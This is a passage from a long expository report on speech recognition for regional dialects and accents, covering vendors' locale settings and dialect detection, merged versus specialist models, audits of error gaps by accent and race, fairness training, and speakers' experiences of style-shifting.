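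Apple's software is closer to the old menu. According to Apple's *SpeechTranscriber*, an app creates a transcriber for one stated locale, so the user or the app has to know the variety in advance. The device then downloads the models it needs. Whether each region has its own model is less clear. Apple says that transcribers with similar settings can share models. The error messages in the developer forum thread *SpeechAnalyzer error "asset not found after attempted download" for certain languages* contain the names "transcription.en" and "transcription.ar", with no region. These names suggest that British and American English may share a download, but they are weak evidence. According to Apple's *reservedLocales*, the locales the system reserves can be variants of the ones an app requested, so the system may also substitute a related locale.

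Microsoft's transcription services handle locale differently. For batch jobs, which process stored recordings, Microsoft refers to base models for the candidate locales, so the locale seems to determine the model. Its fast transcription service also has a multilingual model that works without a stated locale. A customer who had selected en-GB in the fast service complained of American spellings, and Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question forum, replied that the service normalises its text with a shared English model. If so, selecting en-GB doesn't guarantee even British spelling. In Google's earlier single-model experiments, the British label did change "color" to "colour", so a shared model can be trained to apply such a setting.

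### Dialect words or standard Chinese

Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR lets users choose whether dialect speech is transcribed as spoken or translated into standard written Chinese. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that covers 30 languages and 16 Chinese dialects. The family has five versions, for uses such as live transcription and voice messages, and none is specific to a dialect.

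The model receives the audio together with an instruction and optional text, such as the target language or a list of names. Like Whisper, it produces the output piece by piece, with the probability

P(y | x, q, c) = P(y₁ | x, q, c) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, q, c) × …,

where x is the audio, q the instruction, c the optional text and y₁, y₂ and so on the pieces of output. A change in q can therefore change the wording of the transcript without changing the model.

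With this option in the menu, users choose what they want to read, which may be easier than identifying their dialect. Someone dictating a work email may prefer standard Chinese, while an oral historian needs the speaker's own words. Whisper gave Bavarian speakers no such choice and mostly produced Standard German. The choice also affects how to measure errors, because a good translation scores badly against a dialect transcript, and vice versa.

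Alibaba rebalanced its training data to cover dialects better, but its filter for poor transcripts may have removed good dialect recordings. The developers ran a second recogniser on the recordings and discarded any where its output differed from the existing transcript by a WER of more than 30%. If the second recogniser was weak on a dialect, its output would often have differed from correct transcripts of that dialect.

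### Automatic detection between varieties

Automatic language detection usually doesn't choose between dialects. Microsoft tells developers to list only one locale per language, so a British company with American customers has to choose between en-GB and en-US in advance. According to Microsoft's *Implement language identification*, the service always returns one of the listed languages, even if nobody in the recording speaks any of them.

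Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has a system for recorded files that can automatically label the speech as Australian rather than American English, according to its *Language identification with batch transcription jobs*. The system's option for recordings in several languages covers nine varieties of English. In an example from the launch of the detection feature, AWS showed scores of 0.92 for the French of France and 0.08 for Canadian French. These scores seem to work like the probabilities from the dialect identifiers described earlier, but one example isn't enough to tell whether they are calibrated.

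Batch detection works best with at least 30 seconds of speech, which suits an interview better than a voice command. It can also misidentify a variety the customer hasn't listed. AWS warns that if a customer lists Chinese, French and German but the recording is in English, the service will probably produce a German transcript. The option for several languages has only one Arabic code, for the United Arab Emirates, so it can't distinguish a Moroccan speaker from a Syrian one.

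AWS's *languageOptions* allows only one dialect per language in each live audio stream. So neither Microsoft nor Amazon lets its detector choose between British and American English in a live conversation.

| Service | What the language setting does | Automatic choice between varieties of one language |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Chirp 3 and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | conditions or advises one model | one model serves all varieties |
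| Meta, Muse Voice Transcribe | advises one model | one model serves all varieties |
| Alibaba, Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR | instructs one model | each version serves all varieties |
| Apple, SpeechTranscriber | determines the download; regions may share a model | no, the app states one locale |
| Microsoft, Azure Speech | selects a base model in batch jobs; may have less effect elsewhere | no |
| Amazon, recorded files | sets the language code for the job | yes |
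| Amazon, live audio | sets the language code for the stream | no |

These limits matter to an organisation that wants to build its own dialect router on such a service. If it trains a custom model for a dialect and turns on Microsoft's batch detection, the service uses the base models instead. AWS does not allow custom language models with live detection. For recorded files in a single language, it does let customers attach a custom language model and a custom vocabulary to each language code, which comes closest to routing by predicted label. However, if a customer has attached a vocabulary only to American English and the detector classifies the speech as Australian English, the vocabulary has no effect on the transcript. AWS advises listing American English as the only English option, which prevents this mismatch but means the service no longer chooses between English dialects.

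Elsewhere, the organisation would have to run its own dialect identifier first and then send the audio with a fixed setting.

### Storage and memory

Specialist models take up a lot of storage if each is a full model. The 19 single-language models that Olufemi and colleagues trained have about 30 billion weights in total, while their one model for all 19 languages has 1.6 billion. At 16 bits per weight, the 19 models need roughly 61 gigabytes and the single model needs about 3. They consider the single model's slightly higher error rate a small drawback compared with the savings in storage and maintenance.

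With adapters, saving storage is only a minor reason to merge specialist models on a server. One shared model plus 19 adapters of the size Almajai used would have about 2.7 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as the full copies.

Apple's *AssetInventory* describes how the system downloads speech models, updates them and shares them between apps. Each app can reserve only a limited number of locales, to save storage and network traffic, so a household that uses several varieties may have to download some models again. Apple notes that its older speech software needs a connection to the company's servers to recognize speech in some locales, so speakers of those varieties can't dictate offline. In the forum thread about download errors, several developers reported that Arabic was listed as supported but would not install.

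In *Towards a World-English Language Model for On-Device Virtual Assistants*, Apple researchers Jalota, Verwimp and colleagues (2024) tested how much a merged model could save. They explain that on-device assistants usually have a different recogniser for each language, region and type of device. They merged the language models for American, British and Indian English but kept the rest of each recogniser specific to its dialect. The user's setting supplied the dialect label.

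Their final design has one shared network for dictation and one for assistant requests, such as playing music. Each has a small adapter for every dialect and another that all dialects share. The system runs only the parts needed for each request. They also tried a design with more sharing, but it was larger and slower.

| Test (WER in %) | Three separate language models | Larger merged model | Smaller merged model |
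|---|---|---|---|
| American, assistant requests | 3.97 | 3.95 | 3.93 |
| American, dictation | 3.47 | 3.41 | 3.39 |
| American, rare names | 18.24 | 16.83 | 17.32 |
| British, assistant requests | 5.26 | 5.33 | 5.35 |
| British, dictation | 6.16 | 6.18 | 6.25 |
| British, rare names | 16.30 | 16.27 | 16.44 |
| Indian, assistant requests | 6.92 | 6.69 | 6.90 |
| Indian, dictation | 9.62 | 9.18 | 9.42 |
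| Indian, rare names | 26.14 | 23.99 | 24.32 |
| Weights for all three dialects | 111 million | 89 million | 49 million |

The smaller merged model needs less than half as many weights as the three separate models. Indian English, which had the highest error rates, improved by 1.8 points on rare names, which were tested with synthetic speech. British English did slightly worse on all three tests, by 0.09 to 0.14 points. Jalota and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 1.63% on ordinary requests, but the figures in their results table work out to about 0.4%. The more cautious reading is that merging preserved accuracy on common requests and improved it on rare names, except for British speakers.

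The merged language model has 49 million weights, while the three separate models average 37 million each, so a phone that stores only one separate model needs less memory than a phone with the merged one. Merging gives the company fewer models to maintain and saves memory for people who use several varieties, but it may not save memory for a typical user with one dialect.

The smaller merged model was about as fast as a single-dialect model with an equally large vocabulary. It finished an assistant request an average of 359 milliseconds after the user stopped speaking, compared with 334 for the single-dialect model. The slowest 5% of requests took at least 474 milliseconds, compared with 425, a gap slightly larger than the 10% that the researchers treat as random variation. For the larger merged model, the slowest 5% took at least 785 milliseconds, which helps explain why the researchers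 preferred the smaller one even though it was a little less accurate on most tests.

### Testing and updates

Jalota and colleagues argue for merging mainly because maintaining many models takes more work. Before a company can release a new feature, it has to test every combination of language variety and device. Three dialects and four types of device, for example, make 12 combinations, while a merged model needs only four versions. They also mention the environmental impact of training several models.

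Merging dialect models leaves fewer versions to build, but developers still need to test each dialect. Those tests may even become more important, because any update can now affect every speaker. For example, adding Scottish recordings to a shared model can change the results for speakers in Texas, while retraining a separate Scottish model would not.

*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) shows how difficult it can be for one model to handle even two languages. The developers set nine requirements for a release. They capped the error rate for four kinds of Greek and three kinds of English speech, and required at least 95% accuracy in identifying the language when nobody had specified it. The model also had to produce no text on 1,500 clips of silence and noise. None of the training mixtures used for the first seven versions produced a model that met all nine requirements.

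Two of the targets conflicted directly. The model needed at least 1,500 steps of a certain kind of training to reach the target for noisy Greek, but after about 250 steps it no longer identified English accurately enough. A different mixture of data raised the limit for English to about 1,250 steps, which was still too few, and Greek accuracy stopped improving before it reached its target. The developers conclude that the conflict depended on how similar the recordings sounded, not on the amount of data in each language. Dialects of one language sound more alike than Greek and English do, so a shared dialect model could face similar conflicts, though it could also benefit more from what the dialects have in common.

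To catch such a conflict, a team needs a separate test for each dialect, which takes new recordings, transcribers who know the dialect and time before every release. This work is similar for a merged model and a set of specialist models.

Many organisations can use a cheap general-purpose service instead of a local recogniser. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, announced in December 2026, covers 65 languages and costs $0.10 per hour of audio, so transcribing 10,000 hours costs $1,000. That is far less than the salary of an engineer to maintain a set of local models. Microsoft reports an average WER of 4.5% across 64 languages on a standard test, and the lowest error rate of any model tested on a synthetic dataset that includes accented speech. It gives no results by dialect, so a customer in Glasgow or Casablanca would have to test the service on local recordings before relying on it.

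## Audits of error by dialect, and attempts to close the gaps

General-purpose models still transcribe some accents much less accurately than others, but the gap varies widely by product. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) gives results for seven African accents of English.

| Service (WER in %) | Best-served accent | Worst-served accent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o Transcribe | 15.2 | 60.4 | 38.9 |
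| Amazon, AWS Transcribe | 18.2 | 31.0 | 24.5 |
| Microsoft, Azure | 17.6 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.7 | 26.1 | 22.4 |

GPT-4o Transcribe had error rates of 58% to 60% on three of the accents, while no other service in the table exceeded 31% on any accent. This looks more like a specific fault, such as skipped passages or output in the wrong language, than a general difficulty with African speech. The other averages roughly match *AfriVox-v2* (2026), which reports that models with error rates below 5% on standard English tests do five to ten times worse on African accents.

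Switching from GPT-4o Transcribe to Gemini would lower a customer's average error rate by 16.6 points, although the rates for two accents would rise by 3.5 and 5.2 points. Using the best of the four services for each accent would lower the average further, from 22.4% to 20.5%. That reduction is about what Almajai's specialist models achieved with known dialect labels, but it slightly overstates the benefit because the best services were chosen after the results were known. The test dates from November 2025, and Google has since released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe.

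### Black and white American speakers

An older study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), is the best-known audit. It tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 from each group. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest error rates (27% and 15%) and Apple the highest (45% and 23%).

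The averages understate how often a transcript was useless. The WER exceeded 50% for 23% of recordings of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of recordings of white speakers.

Race was only a rough guide to dialect. The median error rate for Black speakers was 20% in Rochester, New York, and 38% in rural Princeville, North Carolina. The Rochester rate was close to the 15% and 18% for white speakers at two sites in California. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 of the recordings and found about a quarter as many per word in Rochester as in Princeville. A router that treated every Black speaker as a speaker of African American English would send many people in Rochester to a specialist model they may not need.

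Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Averaged over the five services, the WER was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers, so pronunciation and rhythm alone can nearly double the error rate. Mojarad and Tang later found that a dropped verb harms recognition more than a reduced consonant does. The two results are compatible, because even if each dropped verb does more harm, speakers drop verbs far less often than they change sounds. On average, the hand-checked recordings were 47 words long and contained 3.5 features of pronunciation but only 0.5 of grammar. Mojarad and Tang also found that the effects of the two features add up without worsening each other, though they can't rule out a moderate interaction. A developer could therefore work on each separately.

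One weakness of the 2020 audit is that all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing people from one region, the Pacific Northwest, who all read the same kind of word list. Across services from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, the average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers. However, each group had only four speakers, and IBM's service had the same error rate for Black and white speakers. The tests were also done in 2022, so they don't show how current products perform.

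The companies have given customers little help. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' disclosures about them, classes the 2020 finding as a risk that the five providers did not disclose either beforehand or afterwards.

### Progress from 2021 to 2025

Larger models and more data have not reliably closed the gaps between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, they compared the accent with the highest average error rate to a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

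The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, though with 16 systems the statistical test could easily miss a modest decline. In the Irish set, one of the two that improved, the gap widened again with the most recent releases and ended at its historical average.

When a newer system did worse than an older one, accuracy usually fell more for speakers of minority accents. On one set of short sentences, the average drop was 14.1 points for people whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, and 2.7 points for mainstream Americans. The largest single drop was 65 points, between a Whisper model and Meta's later MMS. Few customers would have replaced Whisper with MMS for English, since MMS was meant to cover more than a thousand languages. The result is therefore evidence of uneven progress across the field rather than of harm from updating one product.

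Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. The technical reports for these systems contain 61 evaluations on English test sets, and only 12 of those evaluations consider accent diversity at all. A developer who never tests an accent won't notice when recognition of it gets worse. Most of the accents in the study belong to second-language speakers, so the Irish comparison is the most relevant to native dialects.

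### Newcastle, Appalachia and a British bank

Setting a speech recognizer to the right country may do little for a strong regional dialect. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) tested the commercial service Rev AI, set to UK English, on recordings of 83 speakers from the Newcastle area. The average WER was 32%, even though Rev AI had done best of four systems in a preliminary test, where Google's and Deepgram's had high error rates. The study had no comparison group from elsewhere in Britain, so it doesn't show how much of the error was due to dialect.

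Of the 3,005 errors that could be traced to the dialect, 61% involved pronunciation, as when the software transcribed "like" as "lake", and 20% involved vocabulary. In another 10%, the software replaced a local form with a standard one, such as "my life" for "me life", and the remaining 8% involved grammar. Men had significantly more vocabulary errors than women, which suggests that even a model specialized for Newcastle would serve some local speakers better than others.

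The evidence for the Appalachian region of the United States comes from DARLA, an older kind of recogniser that linguists use. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* reports a WER of 59.5% for Southern speech and 47.2% for Midland speech. These error rates are too high to represent current software, but they are more useful for finding causes. *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compared people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading the same two texts, and attributed 50.2% of the errors on the Tennessee speech to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked vowel changes that can, for example, make "ride" sound more like "rahd".

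The bank NatWest has tested how recognition errors affect a voice assistant. For *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) collected spoken banking requests from people with various British accents. A recogniser transcribed each request, and a language model then had to call the right banking function with the right details. Assistants using recognisers with a higher WER made fewer correct calls (a correlation of −0.93), but WER sometimes failed to reflect how well the assistant did its task. For example, hearing "fifteen" for "fifty" is only one wrong word but could cause a payment of the wrong amount. The failures linked to accent also varied considerably between recognisers, so one bank's results may not apply to another's software.

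### What an audit can't separate

YouTube's Spanish captions show how hard it is to attribute a gap in error rates to dialect. YouTube offers one Spanish setting for everyone. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) compared its captions with human transcripts for recordings of 278 speakers from seven places. The word error rate was 16% for Puerto Rico, 18% for Mexico, 20% for Peru, 22% for Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and 24% for Argentina. Women and men had nearly the same error rate overall (20% and 21%).

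But the Mexican recordings were TEDx talks, whereas most of the other speakers read from a script. The Puerto Rican group was five women recorded outside Puerto Rico. When Jimenez and Kern added loudness to their statistical model, the differences between countries were no longer significant. If quiet recordings caused the errors, raising the volume might help more than a recogniser for Argentine Spanish. Google's earlier experience is consistent with this, since Argentine speech had the highest error rate of the five varieties even with its own recogniser. However, people in some places may habitually speak more quietly, in which case adjusting for loudness would hide part of a real regional difference.

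Topic and vocabulary can cause similar confusion. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a test on psychiatric interviews in India, found a WER of 60.76% for English-speaking patients from the west of the country. It attributes this to the patients' frequent use of abbreviations, which would raise the error rate whatever their accent.

Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, compared groups only within the same collection of recordings because they think differences between collections may matter more than differences between speakers. They tested programs that transcribe speech sounds instead of words, and scored the output against pronunciations that software had generated from the written transcript. A program may therefore be marked wrong for correctly transcribing "tes'" when a speaker pronounces "test" that way. For this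 reason, they also calculated a more lenient score that accepts some similar sounds, but the results for most of their languages did not change.

Careful matching tends to leave very few speakers. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) uses clean recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, some with a Punjabi-speaking background and some without. Two of its four groups have only two members. The sample is large enough for a close study of individual errors but too small to estimate a city's average.

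Koenecke and colleagues thought a lack of recordings of Black speakers had probably caused the gap they found, and they recommended collecting more. A specialist model, a dialect token or a different base model might also have reduced the gap. Even measuring a gap well doesn't show which remedy works best, so a developer has to try them on the same recordings.

### Training one model for fairness

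Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss, the number that measures how far the model's output is from the transcripts. Accents with many recordings therefore have the most influence. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, compared this with three alternatives on conversations in 26 accents of English:

- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) calculates the loss for each accent and minimises the highest one. If three accents have losses of 1, 2 and 4, the training step works only on the third.
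- Spectral decoupling adds a penalty of λ‖o‖², where o stands for the model's raw output scores and λ sets the strength. This discourages the model from becoming overconfident because of cues that happen to work for common accents.
- Invariant risk minimisation checks whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss for any one group or recording condition, and penalises the model if so. The aim is to learn features that work equally well everywhere.

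They also combined all of these with ordinary fine-tuning:

L(total) = L(ordinary) + L(DRO) + 0.06·L(spectral) + 0.01·L(invariant).

The next table shows the average WER over the accents, each counting equally, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents.

| Training | Whisper-large, average | Whisper-large, gap | SeamlessM4T-large, average | SeamlessM4T-large, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
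| None | 58.3% | 114.0 | 65.3% | 52.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 | 29.4% | 43.3 |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 | 28.1% | 36.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 35.7% | 31.5 | 26.3% | 28.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 38.3% | 53.2 | 32.8% | 48.6 |
| Combination | 24.1% | 30.8 | 27.1% | 37.6 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, so the fairer comparison is between the combination and ordinary fine-tuning. A gap of 114 points means that unadapted Whisper had a word error rate of at least 114% on some accent. Serditova and Tang describe an earlier test on the same collection that found error rates of over 20% to 30% for poorly served varieties such as Jamaican and Nigerian English, so an average of 58% seems surprisingly high.

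On that comparison, the combination lowered the average for all seven models that Swain and colleagues tested, by 2.6 points for Whisper-large, but widened the gap for four of them, including Whisper-large. Group DRO alone, the method that most directly targets the worst-served group, made both figures worse for Whisper-large and better for SeamlessM4T-large. The gaps are also likely to be noisy, because the collection has 40 hours of speech, including the test recordings, or about an hour and a half per accent.

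The combination does well on the three equity tests when compared with unadapted Whisper. The gap shrinks, and Swain and colleagues report improvement for every accent. The highest error rate also falls, from at least 114% to at most 55%. The upper limit of 55% follows because the best-served accent's error rate can't exceed the average of 24.1%, and the worst-served accent's is 30.8 points above the best. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the combination doesn't narrow the gap for Whisper-large, and the averages don't show whether the worst-served accent improved. With SeamlessM4T, results generally improved, but not for speakers of Urdu-accented and Indian English.

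These results also don't cover speakers outside the collection, for whom adaptation may raise error rates. When Bagat and colleagues fine-tuned all of Whisper-small's weights on second-language accents, recognition of those accents improved, but the WER on native English rose by about 2 points. The gap narrowed partly because recognition got worse for the better-served group, so this approach fails the test that no group should lose accuracy.

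Routing could avoid this harm by leaving native speakers on the original model, as long as the identifier rarely misclassifies them. Fairness training requires accent labels during training but not when the model is in use, so it avoids routing errors. Its 2.6-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is also larger than the 0.8 points Almajai gained from routing by guessed dialect, though the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

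### Adding dialect recordings

More recordings of a dialect can improve a shared model without a special training method. Serditova and Tang cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a particular dialect, or on more varied speech, improved recognition. They also cite one in which fine-tuning made a recogniser more accurate overall but did not change the gap between men and women. In Irish, Ulster speakers still had the highest error rate when the training data was balanced.

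Koenecke and colleagues found a WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Radford and colleagues estimate that sixteen times the data halves the error rate. If dialects followed this pattern, lowering the Black speakers' rate to 19% would take about 11 or 12 times as much African American speech. The true figure could be much lower, especially if developers choose recordings with the features that cause most errors. Developers also discard some of the data they have, and Mojarad and Tang cite evidence that common quality filters remove African American English from text collections more often than mainstream American English.

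*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), by Google researchers, uses a dialect identifier to select recordings for measuring and improving a single American English recogniser. The identifier is used before the product is released, so mislabelling a recording makes the training set slightly less useful. In a router, the same mistake would send a user to the wrong specialist model.

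Google has worked with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, on a collection of African American English recordings. The size of such a collection is a poor guide to its benefit. To measure the benefit, developers have to compare error rates for African American and other speakers before and after training on the collection, using test speakers who are not in it.

New recordings are useful with or without routing, because the same data can train a shared model or a specialist. In Liu and colleagues' Arabic experiments, the two did equally well once the shared model received the true dialect label. For a team that has just collected a few hundred hours of a neglected dialect, a sensible first step is to add them to the shared model's training data and check the results for every group, then test whether a specialist built from that model does better.

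### Technical fault or lack of respect

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that a persistent gap is more than a technical fault. Any recogniser discriminates in the neutral sense that it sorts sounds into words. They argue that this becomes wrongful discrimination when the system consistently fails people whose way of speaking is already stigmatised, because it treats them as less worth accommodating. They call this disrespect and think it can be unintentional. Drawing on the philosopher Deborah Hellman, they add that such failures compound older injustices, for example when a poor transcript harms a job applicant whom employers already judge by accent.

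They also estimate that a five-minute customer service call could take a speaker of African American English two or three minutes longer if each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to notice and correct. This figure is an illustration that assumes about a dozen extra corrections, not a measurement, but it supports their proposal to measure how long different groups need to complete a task. WER alone does not distinguish an error that a user can ignore from one that forces them to start again.

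Choi and Choi attribute the disrespect to the decisions behind the software, such as whose speech to collect, which groups to test and who has to adapt. This is their answer to the objection that software can't disrespect anyone because it has no attitudes. Their argument is therefore most convincing when a company knows about a gap and could reduce it at a reasonable cost. It is weaker for a dialect with hardly any recordings, although a company can still choose whether to look for some.

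The argument also bears on whether equality matters in its own right. Raising the error rate of well-served speakers would close the gap, but speakers of the neglected dialect would still get bad transcripts and would have no more reason to feel respected. For private dictation, only their own error rate seems to matter. The gap matters in practice when people compete. If an employer's software compares interview transcripts, an applicant whose error rate stays at 20% is worse off when everyone else's falls from 20% to 5%.

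Routing only partly fits this account. A good specialist model accommodates a dialect without requiring its speakers to change how they talk, but Choi and Choi also count it as disrespectful to treat people as mere examples of a category. A router that assigns someone a dialect from a few seconds of audio comes close to doing that, especially if the person can't correct it.

Choi and Choi regard better data as vital but not sufficient, and want communities to have a say in how companies use their recordings. They especially object when a company gathers speech from a marginalised group and the system improves mainly for others. By that standard, a company that trains on African American recordings should reduce the error rate for those speakers, not just the overall average.

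## Interviews, case reports and law on labelling speakers by dialect

Many speakers of dialects that speech recognisers handle poorly change how they talk when they use a machine, so their recordings may contain little of the dialect a router labels them with. No published study seems to have asked these speakers whether they want a dialect setting, automatic detection or neither. In the EU, a company can probably use a dialect identifier to choose a recogniser, but the rules are much stricter if similar software infers race or helps to assess asylum claims.

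### What speakers report

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 Black Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. They recorded short videos and answered questions about what they had tried to do and how it went. Twenty-eight said they had changed the way they talk to get better results, 20 said that having to do so bothered them, and 16 found it frustrating. One man said he spoke very clearly and left out the slang he would normally use.

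These figures don't show how common the problem is among Black Americans, because Mengesha and colleagues chose people who had already had recognition errors that they blamed on the way they speak. The participants also disagreed about the cause. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to adjust because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, and nine disagreed.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) analyses answers from a larger survey of 215 people, mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson.

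| Site | People | Said voice technology doesn't consider their background | Chose "I just stop using it" | Would give voice samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | 44% | 48% | 62% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | 52% | 36% | 85% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 63% | 56% | 88% |
| Tucson | 25 | 72% | 80% | 76% |

Repeating the words was the most common response to an error (83%). In Atlanta, 58% said they changed the way they speak. At the other three sites, where the answer options were more detailed, 71% said they slowed down and 60% said they changed their words. A Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Someone in Atlanta reported feeling inadequate when speaking their own first language.

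Liang and Wassink interpret the fourth column as people abandoning the technology, but some may have meant only that they give up on the task at hand. The question was about what people do when they have trouble, and everyone in the survey reported using voice technology regularly. The sites are hard to compare because the team recruited at places such as a conference of Black engineers and a university campus, and Tucson had only 25 participants.

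### Why style-shifting matters to a router

Linguists call this kind of adjustment style-shifting. *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) measured part of it in an experiment comparing how people spoke to an imagined voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), 19 Black adults made 153 recordings. They spoke more slowly to the assistant and varied their pitch less.

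The experiment did not test whether they also used fewer features of African American English. Slower speech is also not specific to one dialect. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, English-speaking children and adults both produced longer and higher-pitched utterances for a device than for a person. The evidence suggesting changes in words and dialect comes mainly from the diary and the survey, which rely on what people say about their own speech.

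If the dialect does change, a label can be right about the person but wrong about the utterance. Suppose a specialist saves 3 points of WER on someone's everyday speech but adds 2 points when they speak in a near-standard way. If they shift in a share q of their requests, routing by their true dialect saves

(1 − q)·3 − q·2

points on average. This is positive only if they shift in fewer than 60% of requests. At 70%, they would lose half a point, even with a perfect label. These numbers are invented, and no experiment seems to have measured the effect.

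A menu choice or a location rule can't adapt to such shifts. An identifier that analyses each utterance could, in principle, send near-standard speech to the pooled model. But if it was trained on interviews or conversations, it may do badly on half-shifted speech that keeps dialect grammar but is unusually slow.

People may keep changing how they speak to machines for some time after recognition improves. In Cohn and Mengesha's experiment, how much people shifted their speech did not depend on how often they reported errors. This is weak evidence, because there were only 19 speakers and all had had trouble with voice technology, but it suggests that people have a general way of talking to machines and don't simply react to the last mistake. A company that launches a good specialist model might therefore see little benefit until users learn that they can speak normally.

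### A menu, automatic detection or neither

In their survey, Liang and Wassink asked about errors, coping, feelings, voice samples and payment, but not about how software should choose a recogniser. The diary study doesn't report a question about this either. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech recognition and related technology. They found that 31 were mainly technical and that there was little work on giving communities a say in how the technology is governed.

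A participant of Guyanese heritage in Miami Beach came closest to requesting a specialist model, telling Liang and Wassink, "We need a Caribbean Alexa." The participant wanted an assistant that knew Caribbean culture as well as Creole, which a dialect recogniser alone would not provide. An Atlanta participant wanted to "just speak normally", which any design that worked well enough would allow.

Three quarters of the people in the survey said they would give voice samples, and 63% said they would pay for a service that recognised diverse dialects better. These answers don't show support for routing, because someone can want to improve a recogniser without wanting it to classify them. The survey's only option for refusing to pay also included the view that users deserve compensation, so the answers don't distinguish people who saw no value in the service from people who thought the company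 owed them something.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend studying models that adapt to each person's speech and finding out how people want their dialect written down. A dialect setting alone wouldn't show which written form a speaker wants, and Alibaba's recogniser already makes the written form a separate choice for Chinese dialects.

A direct study could let the same people use a dialect menu, automatic dialect detection and an unlabelled general model for a few weeks each, without telling them which is most accurate. Asking people their preferences in advance would be less useful, since they may reject a label in principle but accept it if it saves them many corrections, or the reverse.

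### Aboriginal English and community control

Work on Aboriginal English, which about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia speak, shows how much a developer has to decide before building a specialist model. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a project by Google and the University of Western Australia to improve recognition of the variety, but gives no error rates.

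They leave open whether some speakers would rather switch to standard Australian English with a machine to finish a task faster, and whether those speakers would feel differently about messages to family. They believe Indigenous people should be able to use whichever variety they prefer. The variety is hard to define because it ranges from speech close to standard Australian English to speech that most outsiders can't understand. A specialist model trained on one end of that range could work poorly for speakers at the other.

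Hutchinson and colleagues borrow the term "torque" from sociology for the harm of forcing people into categories that don't fit them. They apply it to recognisers that turn Indigenous forms into the spellings of mainstream dictionaries. A dialect menu can cause similar harm if its only English option for Australia is the standard one. Aboriginal English has no standard language code, so software that relies on such codes can't easily list it. The researchers want community members and linguists to help design a code, partly to avoid offensive names given by outsiders.

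The project's safeguards begin with the recordings. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts, and people record themselves at home. The prompts and setting also affect data quality, because uncomfortable speakers may switch to standard English. The team ruled out yarning, an Indigenous form of open-ended conversation and storytelling, because in earlier research it had brought up stories of dispossession and suicide that should not reach a technology company. Indigenous research assistants will remove any sensitive material before the team shares the recordings.

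Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that community control has limits. Google funds the project and set its goal, while an Indigenous committee advises but doesn't run it. The research agreement's clause on Indigenous cultural property only commits the parties to work out together how far Australian protocols should apply. The team expects to make the recordings openly available, subject to the committee's advice. Open access would let other researchers build better recognisers, but make it harder to stop someone from using the recordings to build a dialect identifier that the speakers never agreed to.

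### What a dialect label can reveal

A label such as "Moroccan Arabic" suggests where someone or their family comes from. "African American English" suggests race, and where dialect varies with social class, a local label can suggest class or schooling. These inferences are unreliable for individuals, as Koenecke and colleagues' results from Rochester showed, but an employer or landlord could still act on them. Mengesha and colleagues cite research on discrimination against speakers of African American English in housing, jobs, courts and hospitals.

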